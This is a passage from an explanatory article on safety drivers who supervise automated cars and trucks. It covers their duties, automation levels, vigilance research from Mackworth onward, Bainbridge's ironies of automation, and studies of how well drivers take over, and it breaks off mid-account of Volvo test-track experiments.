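# Safety drivers in partly automated vehicles: attention, skills, pay and the lead driver in truck platoons

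## What is a safety driver?

A safety driver is someone a company pays to ride in a vehicle that drives itself, watch what it does, and take control when it makes a mistake or is about to. Other titles for the job include test operator, safety monitor and, at the robotaxi company Waymo, autonomous specialist. The automated driving system is the hardware and software that steer, brake and watch the road in the driver's place. A takeover is the moment when the driver resumes control.

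Engineers use a more exact term, "in-vehicle fallback test driver", for someone who supervises a prototype on public roads and can brake, accelerate, steer and change gear. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), a voluntary industry document, divides the work into two duties, anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle during one. Like any motorist, a safety driver tries to anticipate what other people on the road will do, but must also anticipate what the software will do.

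### An ordinary shift

The day starts with a briefing. Under the consortium's recommendations, someone from operations tells the crew what has changed in the software since their last drive, which situations the system handles badly, where they are going, and what the roads and weather are like. The crew then walk around the vehicle to check the tyres, windscreen, lights and batteries, and to make sure the sensors are clean and firmly mounted. Some drivers also calibrate the sensors, according to the careers guide Vault.

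Safety drivers can receive little information about new software before they drive with it. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies. One said that engineers usually gave only a rough idea of a new software version and did not know when it might malfunction, which leaves the driver to find out on the road.

The safety driver then keeps watch from behind the wheel, with hands on or near it, depending on the employer. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, describes the work of Waymo's safety drivers, called specialists. While the system drives, the specialist judges whether the situation ahead is beyond what the system can currently handle, but does not navigate, plan a path or work the controls. Some missions also include manual driving, for instance to make maps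 or test hardware.

Safety drivers have little to break up the time. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium says they should not use personal phones, eat, vape, wear earbuds or talk about anything except the safe operation of the vehicle. Its baseline is a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving. The drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed typically drove for no more than an hour at a stretch, some alone and others with an engineer on board. The consortium recommends a crew of two for early-stage testing, so that the driver can concentrate on safety while the other person helps monitor the system.

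The driver takes over by braking, accelerating or turning the wheel. For 23 of the 26 interviewees, the system then shut down and they had to do all the driving. The reason for a takeover may be small, such as a low object that the radar misses. One interviewee's company had warned its drivers that this happened often, but he found it hard to act on the warning when an obstacle suddenly appeared.

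The vehicle records each takeover so that engineers can study what went wrong. Engineers learn more when the driver lets an error unfold, because an early takeover prevents them from seeing what the car would have done next. The driver's duty to help them learn therefore conflicts with the duty to keep the car safe. One interviewee said that his company wanted drivers to be "less sensitive to takeovers" for this reason. Another's manager told staff never to test the car's limits. The drivers said that in an emergency they forgot about company policy and took the wheel.

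At the end of the shift, the crew tell the engineers whether the test met its objectives, log the system's faults, describe the traffic and weather, and report every unplanned intervention and any traffic violations or damage. Many such reports count "disengagements". California's testing rules define a disengagement as a switch to manual control because the technology failed or because safety required it. In everyday use the word covers any switch to manual control, including one for a rest break, so the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium avoids it. A raw count of disengagements is a poor guide to how often a person prevented a crash.

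### The levels of automation, and why a level 4 car has a driver

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 the driver gets warnings and momentary help at most. A level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a level 2 system helps with both. At both levels the human must supervise constantly and be ready to act, even without warning. From level 3 upwards the system performs the entire driving task while it is switched on. At level 3 a human must respond when the system requests it. A level 4 system needs no human within set conditions, such as a particular city in fair weather, and a level 5 system needs none anywhere.

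Favaro and colleagues point out that under the SAE standard, a system designed for level 4 remains level 4 even when a specialist monitors it and intervenes during testing. The level describes the job that the designers intend the system to do, though a prototype may do that job badly.

In practice, the human in that car does the same thing as a level 2 driver, watching all the time and taking over without being asked. Studies of private motorists using level 2 systems are therefore relevant to safety drivers, although those motorists have no special training and are not paid to stay attentive.

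A higher level of automation can even mean less help for the safety driver. Interviewees told Chu and colleagues that a level 3 car in difficulty would hand control to the driver, whereas a level 4 car would put itself into a safe state, for example by pulling over, and wait. Neither could cope with everything on a public road, so in both the driver had to spot danger and act before it arrived.

### Who can steer, who can stop and who can only advise

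A test driver has the full set of controls, as does a monitor who sits in the driver's seat of a robotaxi carrying passengers. In London, where Uber and the software company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026, a licensed driver must sit in that seat and stay ready to intervene throughout the journey (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

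An employee who monitors the car from the front passenger seat has a different job from one in the driver's seat. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, its monitors rode in the front passenger seat. From there a person can order the car to stop but has no pedals and cannot properly steer.

Attendants in low-speed shuttles are often in a similar position, because many of these vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. The attendant looks after the passengers and can press an emergency stop button. Some shuttles also have a hand-held controller, which lets the attendant move the vehicle slowly around an obstacle.

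"Observer", a title that some companies use in automated trucks, is harder to pin down. A truck with a conventional cab leaves the wheel and pedals within reach of whoever sits behind them, so the observer's powers depend on the company's instructions more than on the equipment. An observer who may take over is a safety driver under another name. One who may only take notes is not. (The lead driver of a truck platoon, a line of trucks linked by radio, is a separate case, since that person drives the first truck.)

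A remote supervisor watches or assists vehicles from elsewhere. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person tells a stuck vehicle where to go while the system still does the driving, from remote driving, in which the person takes over all the driving from a distance. Tesla appears to use remote driving for its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Elon Musk told shareholders in early December 2026 that the cars get stuck and that staff drive them remotely, according to a CNBC report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*.

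There has been less time to develop standards for this kind of remote work. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) left out remote test drivers because too little was known about testing with them to offer even preliminary advice.

Companies also employ people who support a fleet on the streets. TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that studied these operators, says they take over driving when a vehicle needs manual control, give roadside support and help passengers. They spend much of their day waiting.

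### How the job arose, and where it survives

Waymo began in 2009 as the Google Self-Driving Car Project. In 2012 and 2013, Google let employees from outside the development team supervise an early freeway system after two hours of training. Their lapses of attention were one reason the company turned to level 4, a design that does not rely on a human driver. Developing it still required tests on public roads with a person in the driver's seat.

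Chu and colleagues report that most countries with rules for road testing required at least one human supervisor in each vehicle. When they conducted their interviews in 2022, Chinese law required one at every level of automation. As test fleets grew, companies began hiring experienced drivers to supervise the vehicles, many of them from taxis and ride-hailing platforms. SAE International first issued its road-testing guidance in 2015, and the consortium published its advice on selecting and training these drivers in 2019.

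By late 2026, testing with a safety driver has become a stage that the leading robotaxi companies go through for each new city or vehicle. Waymo's plan for Charlotte follows the usual order. In July 2026 the company had specialists behind the wheel, and it planned to offer driverless rides to employees next and then to the public, according to WSOC-TV's *Specialists behind the wheel as Waymo tests driverless tech in Charlotte* (2026).

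The period with a safety driver can be fairly short. Motional, a robotaxi company owned mainly by Hyundai, began offering rides on the Uber app in Las Vegas in March 2026 with a human at the wheel and removed the human on 2 December, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026). Nuro, which is preparing a service with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, removed the safety driver from its San Francisco Bay Area tests in November, and GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) gives early 2027 as the target for public rides.

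London is the clearest case of a commercial service that still needs a safety driver. Uber and Wayve started there with 15 cars. CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* attributes the supervisor on board to regulators who do not yet allow full autonomy. According to Popa, the more exact reason is that Transport for London licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, and that licence requires a driver. Britain has had a permit scheme for driverless passenger trials since 15 May 2026, but as of early September no operator had completed even the first stage of the process in London.

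Automated long-distance trucking also lags behind robotaxis. Kodiak, a developer of automated trucks, planned to start driverless long-haul runs by the end of 2026. In September, it had completed 93% of its safety case, the structured argument that the trucks are safe enough to run without a driver (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026). On 1 December, it was still nearing its first driverless highway run (Fisher, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight*, 2026). California issued its first permits to test automated trucks only in August, to Kodiak and its competitor Aurora, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026).

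### Rarer interventions, no less urgent

As the system improves, the safety driver has to act less often and spends more of the job only watching. In an invented but plausible example, a test car averages 25 miles an hour and needs a human once every 10 miles. Its safety driver acts about every 24 minutes, or 100 times in 40 hours of driving. If the system improves a hundredfold, the driver acts once in those 40 hours. After another tenfold improvement, the driver acts once in 400 hours, which is ten weeks of full-time watching.

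The time available for each takeover has not changed. At 25 miles an hour, a car covers about 11 metres every second. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead and the system does not react, the driver has less than three seconds to respond, whether the last takeover was 20 minutes ago or two months ago.

In 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium warned that test drivers must stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer, and advised companies to consider this when setting working hours. It also expected cameras that monitor the driver to become more important as the technology matured, because drivers' minds are more likely to wander during a long run without incidents. Favaro and colleagues connect this difficulty to the "irony of automation": as automation improves, people pay less attention to it and become less able to resume control.

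In the example above, the employer pays for 40 hours of work both before and after the hundredfold improvement, but the number of interventions falls from 100 to one. It still has to pay for all 40 hours because it can't know beforehand in which hour the driver will need to intervene.

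## Why does attention fade when a system rarely fails?

A safety driver who has to act once in 40 hours must notice that one occasion, even though watching makes no difference the rest of the time. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate its suspicion that radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched.

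### Mackworth's clock

In 1948, Mackworth described a test that used a blank clock face with a single pointer. The pointer jumped forward one step every second, but 12 times in each half hour, out of about 1,800 movements, it jumped two steps. Observers sat alone with the clock for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump.

Double jumps were easy to see for anyone paying attention, but observers missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and 26% in the second. The miss rate then rose only slightly, to about 28% in the last half hour. A telephone call partway through the session improved detection for a while, so tired eyes are unlikely to have been the main cause of the decline.

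Psychologists use the term vigilance decrement for this fall in detection and for a slowing of response. Most of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes of a task, and performance levels off over the following 30 to 90 minutes, according to *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of 20 studies of partly automated driving.

### Seeing less or reporting less

Mackworth counted hits, the real signals that an observer reports. Later researchers also count false alarms, the harmless events that an observer reports by mistake. They need both numbers to distinguish two reasons why hits can fall. The observer may lose sensitivity, becoming worse at telling a hazard from a harmless event. Or the observer's response bias may change, so that they can still tell the two apart but want more evidence before reacting.

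Suppose an observer sees 100 hazards and 100 harmless objects in each half hour. The observer reports 84 of the hazards at first but only 69 in each of the two later half hours, for a different reason each time. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | First half hour | Later, if more reluctant to report | Later, if less able to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards reported | 84 | 69 | 69 |
| Harmless objects reported | 16 | 7 | 31 |
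| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Bias (c) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

To calculate sensitivity, researchers convert the hit and false-alarm percentages into positions on the normal curve, where 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. They then subtract the false-alarm figure from the hit figure, which gives 2 for the first half hour. Bias is minus half the sum of the two figures. A positive value means the observer is reluctant to report anything.

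An employer can change a driver's bias with an instruction, but no instruction will restore lost sensitivity. The Chinese company that wanted its drivers to be "less sensitive to takeovers" was, in these terms, asking them to shift their bias and be more reluctant to take over.

### The decrement in simulated automated cars

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether people who supervise an automated car show the same decline. Their 22 participants were young motorists with no training as safety drivers. Each supervised a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards that the automation could not detect. By the end, they detected about 30% fewer hazards than at the start and reacted more slowly to the ones they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, and found it hard to stay engaged.

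The same group ran a larger experiment with 60 licensed drivers, again private motorists. The simulated car travelled at 60 mph through fog on a straight rural road. Every two or four seconds it passed another car waiting at a junction, visible for about a third of a second. Most of these cars had stopped safely, but about one in 19 stuck out some 40 centimetres into the lane, and the driver had to press a button on seeing one.

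Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reported that accuracy fell by between 7% and 21% over the 40 minutes, depending on the version of the task. Even in the first ten minutes, the best group's success rate was only about 88%. Nearly all the decline came between the first ten minutes and the second. Mackworth's experiment showed a similar pattern, but the decline came later.

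Neither experiment had a group that drove manually, so 40 minutes of any kind of driving might have caused the decline. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2024) added a manual group. Those drivers did the hazard task equally well throughout, while people who supervised the automation raised more false alarms as time went on and got worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones.

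McWilliams and Ward describe an experiment that offers some support. In it, 22 motorists drove on a real highway and pressed a button whenever they felt a vibration. They responded more slowly with partial automation than without it, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive.

Other researchers have found no clear decline. In two of the simulator studies that McWilliams and Ward reviewed, participants had to spot a particular billboard or red cars, and their reaction times did not change significantly. In a student project at Old Dominion University, Brooks found that people listening for sounds did not get worse at detecting them during either manual or partly automated driving. That is weak evidence, but it fits a pattern in which the result depends heavily on what people have to detect. A person can keep hearing tones well while getting worse at judging whether a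 half-hidden car is about to pull out.

### Three explanations for the decline

One explanation is that watching uses up mental resources faster than the brain can replace them. Joel Warm, the psychologist most associated with this view, argued that vigilance tasks look restful but are hard work. If this explanation is right, people should miss more signals when the task is more demanding, and their performance should decline more steeply.

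The 60-driver experiment tested both predictions. Half the drivers saw twice as many cars as the others, and half could not predict which side of the road the next car would be on. Drivers missed more hazards when cars came more often and when they could not predict the side. Their distress rose in every version of the task, and workload ratings were above the midpoint of the scale. But performance did not decline significantly faster in the harder versions, possibly because the groups of 15 were too small to show a difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that monitoring takes effort, but weaker evidence that the effort uses up a limited supply, since almost any theory predicts that people miss more when they have more to look at.

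In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber and colleagues (2019) found that people supervising several drones at once had trouble staying vigilant, and that more distressed operators did worse when the task was demanding. They still concluded that Warm's theory might need to be modified for work that involves several tasks but a low workload, because people change how they do such work as they tire.

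A rival explanation is that the driver has so little to do that attention drifts to other things, such as dinner or an argument at home. In *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, Körber, Cingel and colleagues (2015) had 20 people complete a monotonous simulated motorway drive of about 42 minutes. The participants reported more mind-wandering in the last five minutes than in the first five. McWilliams and Ward note that people also tend to report less workload after partly automated driving than after manual driving. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that supervision overloads them.

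The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Greenlee's participants had to make a difficult judgement every few seconds, while a driver on an empty motorway may have nothing to judge for minutes. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload*, accept that too much and too little workload can both harm vigilance. A safety driver could face both in one shift, with a crowded city centre in the morning and a quiet ring road after lunch. Some psychologists combine the explanations by proposing that a person's mental resources stay roughly constant but control over them weakens with time, so more and more of them go to daydreams.

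The third explanation is expectation. People who rarely see a hazard come to think that the next odd shape is probably nothing, so they wait for more evidence before they react. This can be rational. In the 60-driver experiment, one car in ten was dangerous during practice but only about one in 19 during the real drive. Drivers became more reluctant to press the button, and their hits and false alarms both fell.

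Expectation cannot fully explain the decline, because drivers' sensitivity also fell. They became worse at distinguishing the cars, which a change in willingness to respond would not produce. In the 2024 comparison with manual driving, false alarms rose during automated driving, the opposite of what would happen if drivers were only growing more reluctant to respond. Still, expectation probably matters more on the road than in these experiments, because a participant who saw a hazard two minutes ago has more reason to expect another than a safety driver who last saw one days ago.

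Researchers have not settled which explanation is right for automated driving. McWilliams and Ward found that authors often attributed the same measurements to different causes. For example, one paper took slower reactions as evidence of tiredness, while another took them as evidence of mind-wandering. Heart rate was an exception. In studies outside driving, mind-wandering goes with a higher heart rate, but people in automated cars tend to have a lower one. This suggests tiredness from having too little to do, though their heart rate might also be lower because they have stopped steering.

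### Complacency and passive fatigue are different problems

The vigilance decrement can affect even a person who follows every instruction and never looks away from the road. Automation complacency is checking the system less because it has been reliable so far. Passive fatigue is tiredness from having too little to do, rather than from lack of sleep or overwork.

Attention can fade because of a vigilance decrement, too much trust in the system, or drowsiness. A new safety driver can suffer a vigilance decrement within half an hour on the first morning, before having any reason to trust the car. After three months without a serious error by the car, the same driver may check less from the start of a shift, even when fully rested. A driver who trusts the car very little may still grow drowsy on a straight road. A break could help with the decrement, but it will not reduce trust in the car.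 To counter too much trust, drivers need to know where the system fails, or someone has to check where they are looking, while drowsy drivers need something to do.

An experiment on emergency braking gives the clearest evidence here on complacency. In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020), 48 people drove through a simulated suburb in cars whose automatic brakes either missed some hazards, worked perfectly or braked when there was no danger. Later the system failed in a situation that could have been fatal. Drivers whose brakes were less sensitive had been watching more carefully and coped better with the failure. With more automation, drivers did worse, whichever kind of brakes they had. (The experimenters called the car level 3, but its driver had to monitor it, as at level 2.)

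The experiment suggests that when a car brakes too readily, its driver can learn to leave the braking to it. This does not mean that companies should build cars that fail more often. Each extra miss is another chance for a crash, and the gain in attention would have to outweigh that risk.

The most relevant experiment on passive fatigue used a real car, driven round a two-kilometre loop on a test track near Stuttgart at no more than 50 km/h. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, recorded the brain activity of 23 motorists with no experience of automated vehicles. Each spent 17 minutes in each of three conditions: driving manually, supervising the car constantly as at level 2, and sitting in the same car after being told that it would ask for help in advance, as at level 3.

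Participants found the level 3 ride the least demanding, rating their workload about 11 points lower than in the level 2 ride and 14 points lower than when driving. They also felt sleepier than when they drove themselves. Their brain activity matched these ratings. Theta waves at the front of the head, which strengthen with mental effort, were weaker, and alpha waves, which strengthen with fatigue, were stronger.

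The level 2 ride, however, is the better comparison for safety drivers. Workload, sleepiness and brain activity on that ride did not differ significantly from those in manual driving. Being told to supervise may have kept people alert for 17 minutes, but that is a small part of a shift. The researchers did not test whether anyone missed a hazard.

More recent simulator studies have focused on measuring the driver in finer detail. *Mind the road* (2025) describes a trial of a new mobile system for recording brain activity, with 28 people in manual and partly automated drives. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the eyes of 34 motorists in a level 3 simulator. The drivers looked mainly at the road when they were driving, but looked for long periods at a tablet beside the wheel when the car took over, although nobody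 had given them another task.

Drivers reading the tablet were, in a sense, supervising the system, even if they looked complacent, because it showed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and how well the car could detect its surroundings. But a display can show only what the car has detected. If the car misses a cyclist, the driver has to see the cyclist through the windscreen.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

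The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before anyone hired a safety driver. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

1. Designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These need not add up to a sensible job.
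2. One leftover task is to watch for faults. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and people stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time.
3. The company installed the automation because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. A person cannot follow a computer's decisions in real time. The most they can do is decide whether the results look acceptable.
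4. The other leftover task is to take over. Manual skill fades without practice, and an operator who has only been watching lacks an up-to-date sense of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire that sense.
5. A takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so it calls for more skill than usual. It falls to somebody who has had less practice than usual.

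Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She also foresaw an argument about wages, because workers whose job has shrunk to monitoring may insist on high pay as the last sign of a status that the work no longer justifies. She called such a job "very boring but very responsible" and knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

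She doubted the usual methods of keeping operators attentive. Companies made operators write down instrument readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. She also did not favour adding artificial failures to give operators more to notice, because they would then stop trusting the system.

Much of this applies to the safety driver, but the second step needs some changes. Bainbridge states the half-hour limit too strongly. Mackworth's observers became less reliable, but they still caught more than 70% of the double jumps after two hours. Missing the other 28% would still be dangerous on the road, where one of the missed events could be a pedestrian. Bainbridge's remedy of an automatic alarm is also less useful there. A chemical plant can sound an alarm when a temperature passes a limit, but a car can't warn its driver about a pedestrian it has failed to detect.

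A road is also more interesting than a panel of steady dials. Traffic moves, lights change, and an observant driver can follow what the car is doing and guess what it will do next. It is hard to tell from laboratory studies whether this is enough to keep attention from fading, partly because hazards are so common in them.

### Three to five hours between events

Corcoran, McGehee and Noonan (2019), in *A temporal analysis of safety drivers taking back control*, studied Waymo's safety drivers and suspected that the drivers' vigilance might be declining. They urged the company to report takeovers by time rather than by distance. McWilliams and Ward take a figure of one necessary interaction every 150 to 250 miles from this analysis. At 50 mph, that is one every three to five hours. At a city speed of 25 mph, the wait is six to ten hours, so a driver could easily finish a shift without any.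 The wait has probably grown since 2019, given that Waymo now runs cars with nobody at the wheel.

Experiments use far higher rates. *From Mackworth's clock to the open road* (Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016), a review from Delft University of Technology, covers 69 tasks that researchers have used to study drivers' vigilance. The lowest signal rate it lists for a driving task is 4.8 an hour. It also quotes an older rule of thumb that a task may no longer be a true test of vigilance above 60 to 90 signals an hour.

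| Task | Signals per hour |
|---|---|
| 60-driver experiment, faster version | 96 |
| 60-driver experiment, slower version | 48 |
| Mackworth's clock | 24 |
| Rarest signals in a driving task listed by Cabrall and colleagues | 4.8 |
| Waymo safety driver at 50 mph, 2019 figure | 0.2 to 0.33 |

Mackworth's observers had something to report about 70 to 120 times as often as the safety driver does. Drivers in the faster version of the 60-driver experiment faced a hazard about every 38 seconds, slightly too often by the rule of thumb.

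Researchers have a practical reason for making hazards more frequent in experiments than on the road. The 22 people in the 2018 experiment spent less than 15 hours in the simulator between them. At the Waymo rate they would have met three to five hazards in total, too few to measure a decline in detection. Studying rare events at their natural frequency would take hundreds of participants or much longer sessions.

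The Delft review also casts doubt on the comparison between driving and the classic experiments. Cabrall and colleagues took 18 features from the most cited work on vigilance, such as rare signals, a long and monotonous task, an observer working alone and no feedback on performance. They then counted how many each of the 69 tasks had. Actual driving tasks, like keeping in lane or braking for a pedestrian, had 36% of the features on average, compared with 64% for artificial tasks in driving studies, such as pressing a button at a tone.

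The driving tasks scored low partly because of poor reporting, so the real gap between them and the artificial tasks is smaller than it looks. The original papers gave too little information to judge 46% of the driving tasks' features, and only eight of the 39 driving tasks had a stated signal rate. Only 18% of the features were definitely absent. Among the features the reviewers could judge, about two-thirds matched for the driving tasks, compared with nearly three-quarters for the artificial tasks.

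Hazards on the road often develop gradually, whereas the double jumps of Mackworth's pointer came without warning. A pedestrian, for example, walks to the kerb and looks the wrong way before stepping out. A safety driver can use such hints, and so could do better than the laboratory results suggest. However, most of the driving tasks in the review involved manual driving, in which steering keeps the person busy. Supervising without steering is closer to Mackworth's task than manual driving is.

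The driving experiments probably exaggerate the problem in some ways. Nobody in a simulator can get hurt, and the simulated hazards disappeared into fog after a third of a second, which few real hazards do. A simulated road may also be duller than a real one. James Szalma and others found in 2014 that detection held steady over time when observers moved through a realistic three-dimensional scene, which suggests that dull displays cause some of the decline. However, Greenlee and colleagues found a decline even though their simulated drives also moved through a scene.

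In other ways the experiments overstate how attentive drivers would be at work. In the 60-driver study, participants handed over their phones and watches and knew that hazards would come, because they had just practised on them. They watched for 40 minutes, while the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's baseline allows two hours of automated driving between breaks. They were also new to the work, so they had not had months of uneventful driving to make them complacent.

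## How well do people take over when they are needed?

Noticing a hazard is only the first step of a takeover. Suppose a cyclist swings out around a parked van ahead of a test car. The safety driver must notice the cyclist, understand that the car is not slowing, decide to stop waiting, and brake. The driver must then steady the car by bringing it back to a sensible speed and position without hitting anything else.

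Researchers usually time only part of a takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input, typically turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Other researchers measure only until the driver's hands return to the wheel, which happens earlier. This is a poor measure of readiness, because drivers do this about as fast in a hard situation as in an easy one.

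Even a driver's first conscious input can be wrong. In the experiment reported in *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, more than three-quarters of drivers steered and accelerated instead of braking after the automation failed. A third of those drivers later believed they had braked. Accelerating is sometimes right, but drivers should know when they are doing it.

The danger often grows after the driver has begun to respond. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers by private motorists using level 2 systems on real roads. They left out cases in which the driver took over to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by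 the speed at which it is closing) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. About a quarter of the conflicts remained unresolved after five seconds.

The motorists were not necessarily driving badly. If the gap is *s* and the closing speed is *c*, braking at a steady *c*²/(2*s*) relative to the vehicle ahead is just enough to avoid a collision. The time to collision starts to rise only when the driver brakes more than twice as hard, above *c*²/*s*. With a gap of 30 metres closing at 10 metres per second, those rates are 1.7 and 3.3 m/s². A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² will avoid the crash even though the time to collision keeps falling for a while. Still, researchers who stop measuring when the driver first brakes miss the part of the takeover that decides the outcome.

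### Requested and unprompted takeovers

In most experiments, the car sounds a chime or shows a message when the driver needs to take over, and the researchers time the response from that moment. A safety driver usually has to take over without any such prompt. Researchers call it a silent failure when a system misses a hazard and gives no warning, as happened before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

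Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied silent failures with 48 private motorists in a simulator. Each driver faced six failures, each involving a hazard such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board. The hazard, or a clue to it like the board, came into view 8 to 15 seconds ahead. In 32 of the 218 events analysed, about 15%, the driver did not take over. Drivers failed to take over more often at night and when the hazard was hidden at first. When they did take over, they did so about 0.6 seconds later at night and 1.1 seconds later for hidden hazards.

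These motorists had practised responding to a silent failure just before the drive and then met one about every five minutes, so their attention had less time to fade than a safety driver's. But a safety driver knows the vehicle far better than a volunteer who is new to it.

### Takeover times and time budgets

Much of what researchers know about takeover times comes from requested takeovers by private motorists. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average. In one study of unhurried takeovers, cited by Wang and Zhou, times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

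Much of this spread comes from the time budget, which is the time between the request and when the driver must be in control. Liang and colleagues use a common classification in which a takeover is highly urgent with a budget of 8 seconds or less and relaxed with 15 seconds or more. Drivers tend to use the time they get, so longer budgets make takeovers slower but usually better. Drivers brake or swerve too hard when the budget is very short, and they may take the request for a false alarm when it is very long. The review therefore recommends predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer.

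In a silent failure, where the car gives no warning, nobody can set how much time the driver has to take over. That time depends on when the hazard comes into view and how fast the car is going, and the driver uses some of it working out that the car will not respond.

Drivers take longer to take over in dense traffic. In one experiment that the review covers, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds. Older drivers were slower than younger ones in one study but not in another. Holding something, such as a tablet, also slows people down, but safety drivers should not be doing that anyway, so the figures on traffic matter more for them.

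### Workload and situation awareness

Situation awareness is a driver's grasp of what is around the car, what it means and what will happen next. Spare capacity is the difference between what drivers feel able to handle and what the situation demands. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) compared how the two affect takeovers. In the study, 57 drivers each took over nine times on a simulated motorway, and each request came seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash scene. Before each request the drivers did a memory task of varying difficulty, and the traffic ranged from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre.

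Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, especially in their first, reflexive movements. Spare mental capacity had more effect on how well they then carried out the manoeuvre. A safety driver who has followed every movement at a busy junction may therefore react at once but handle the car badly, because watching the traffic has used up their spare capacity.

A fast response can also cause a different crash. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues describe a Waymo prototype in Mountain View, California, that decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop. The test driver took over as a precaution and braked, and a vehicle that had been changing lanes behind the car hit it from behind. The driver acted in time to protect the pedestrian but had few options other than braking.

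The kind of hazard may matter more than whether the driver is also doing another task. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had drivers in a simulator respond to either a pedestrian or a crash scene while they had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than crash scenes did, and the extra tasks had smaller effects. Unlike a stationary wreck, a pedestrian may move, so the driver has to guess what they will do.

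In the silent-failure experiment too, drivers who reported better situation awareness were more likely to take over. This result needs some caution because they filled in the questionnaire after each event, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well feel more aware than someone who has just hit one.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

The most troubling evidence comes from three experiments on a Swedish test track, which Trent Victor and colleagues, most of them at Volvo Cars, published in 2018. The 106 participants were Volvo Cars employees, but none were test drivers or worked on automated driving. Each supervised a car that steered itself almost perfectly while following another car, mostly at 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable dummy car. The participant then had about three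 seconds to react, although the obstacle had also been briefly visible on a bend 14 seconds before the car reached it.

In the first experiment, 30 people received only brief instructions to supervise the car, which braked by itself. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one person steered before the car braked.

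The next 16 people read a manual that stressed their responsibility, and the car reminded them whenever they looked away for too long. This time the car did not brake. Halfway through the drive it drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five drove into the rubbish bag. The reminders had kept their eyes on the road, and all five were looking ahead throughout the five seconds before they hit it.

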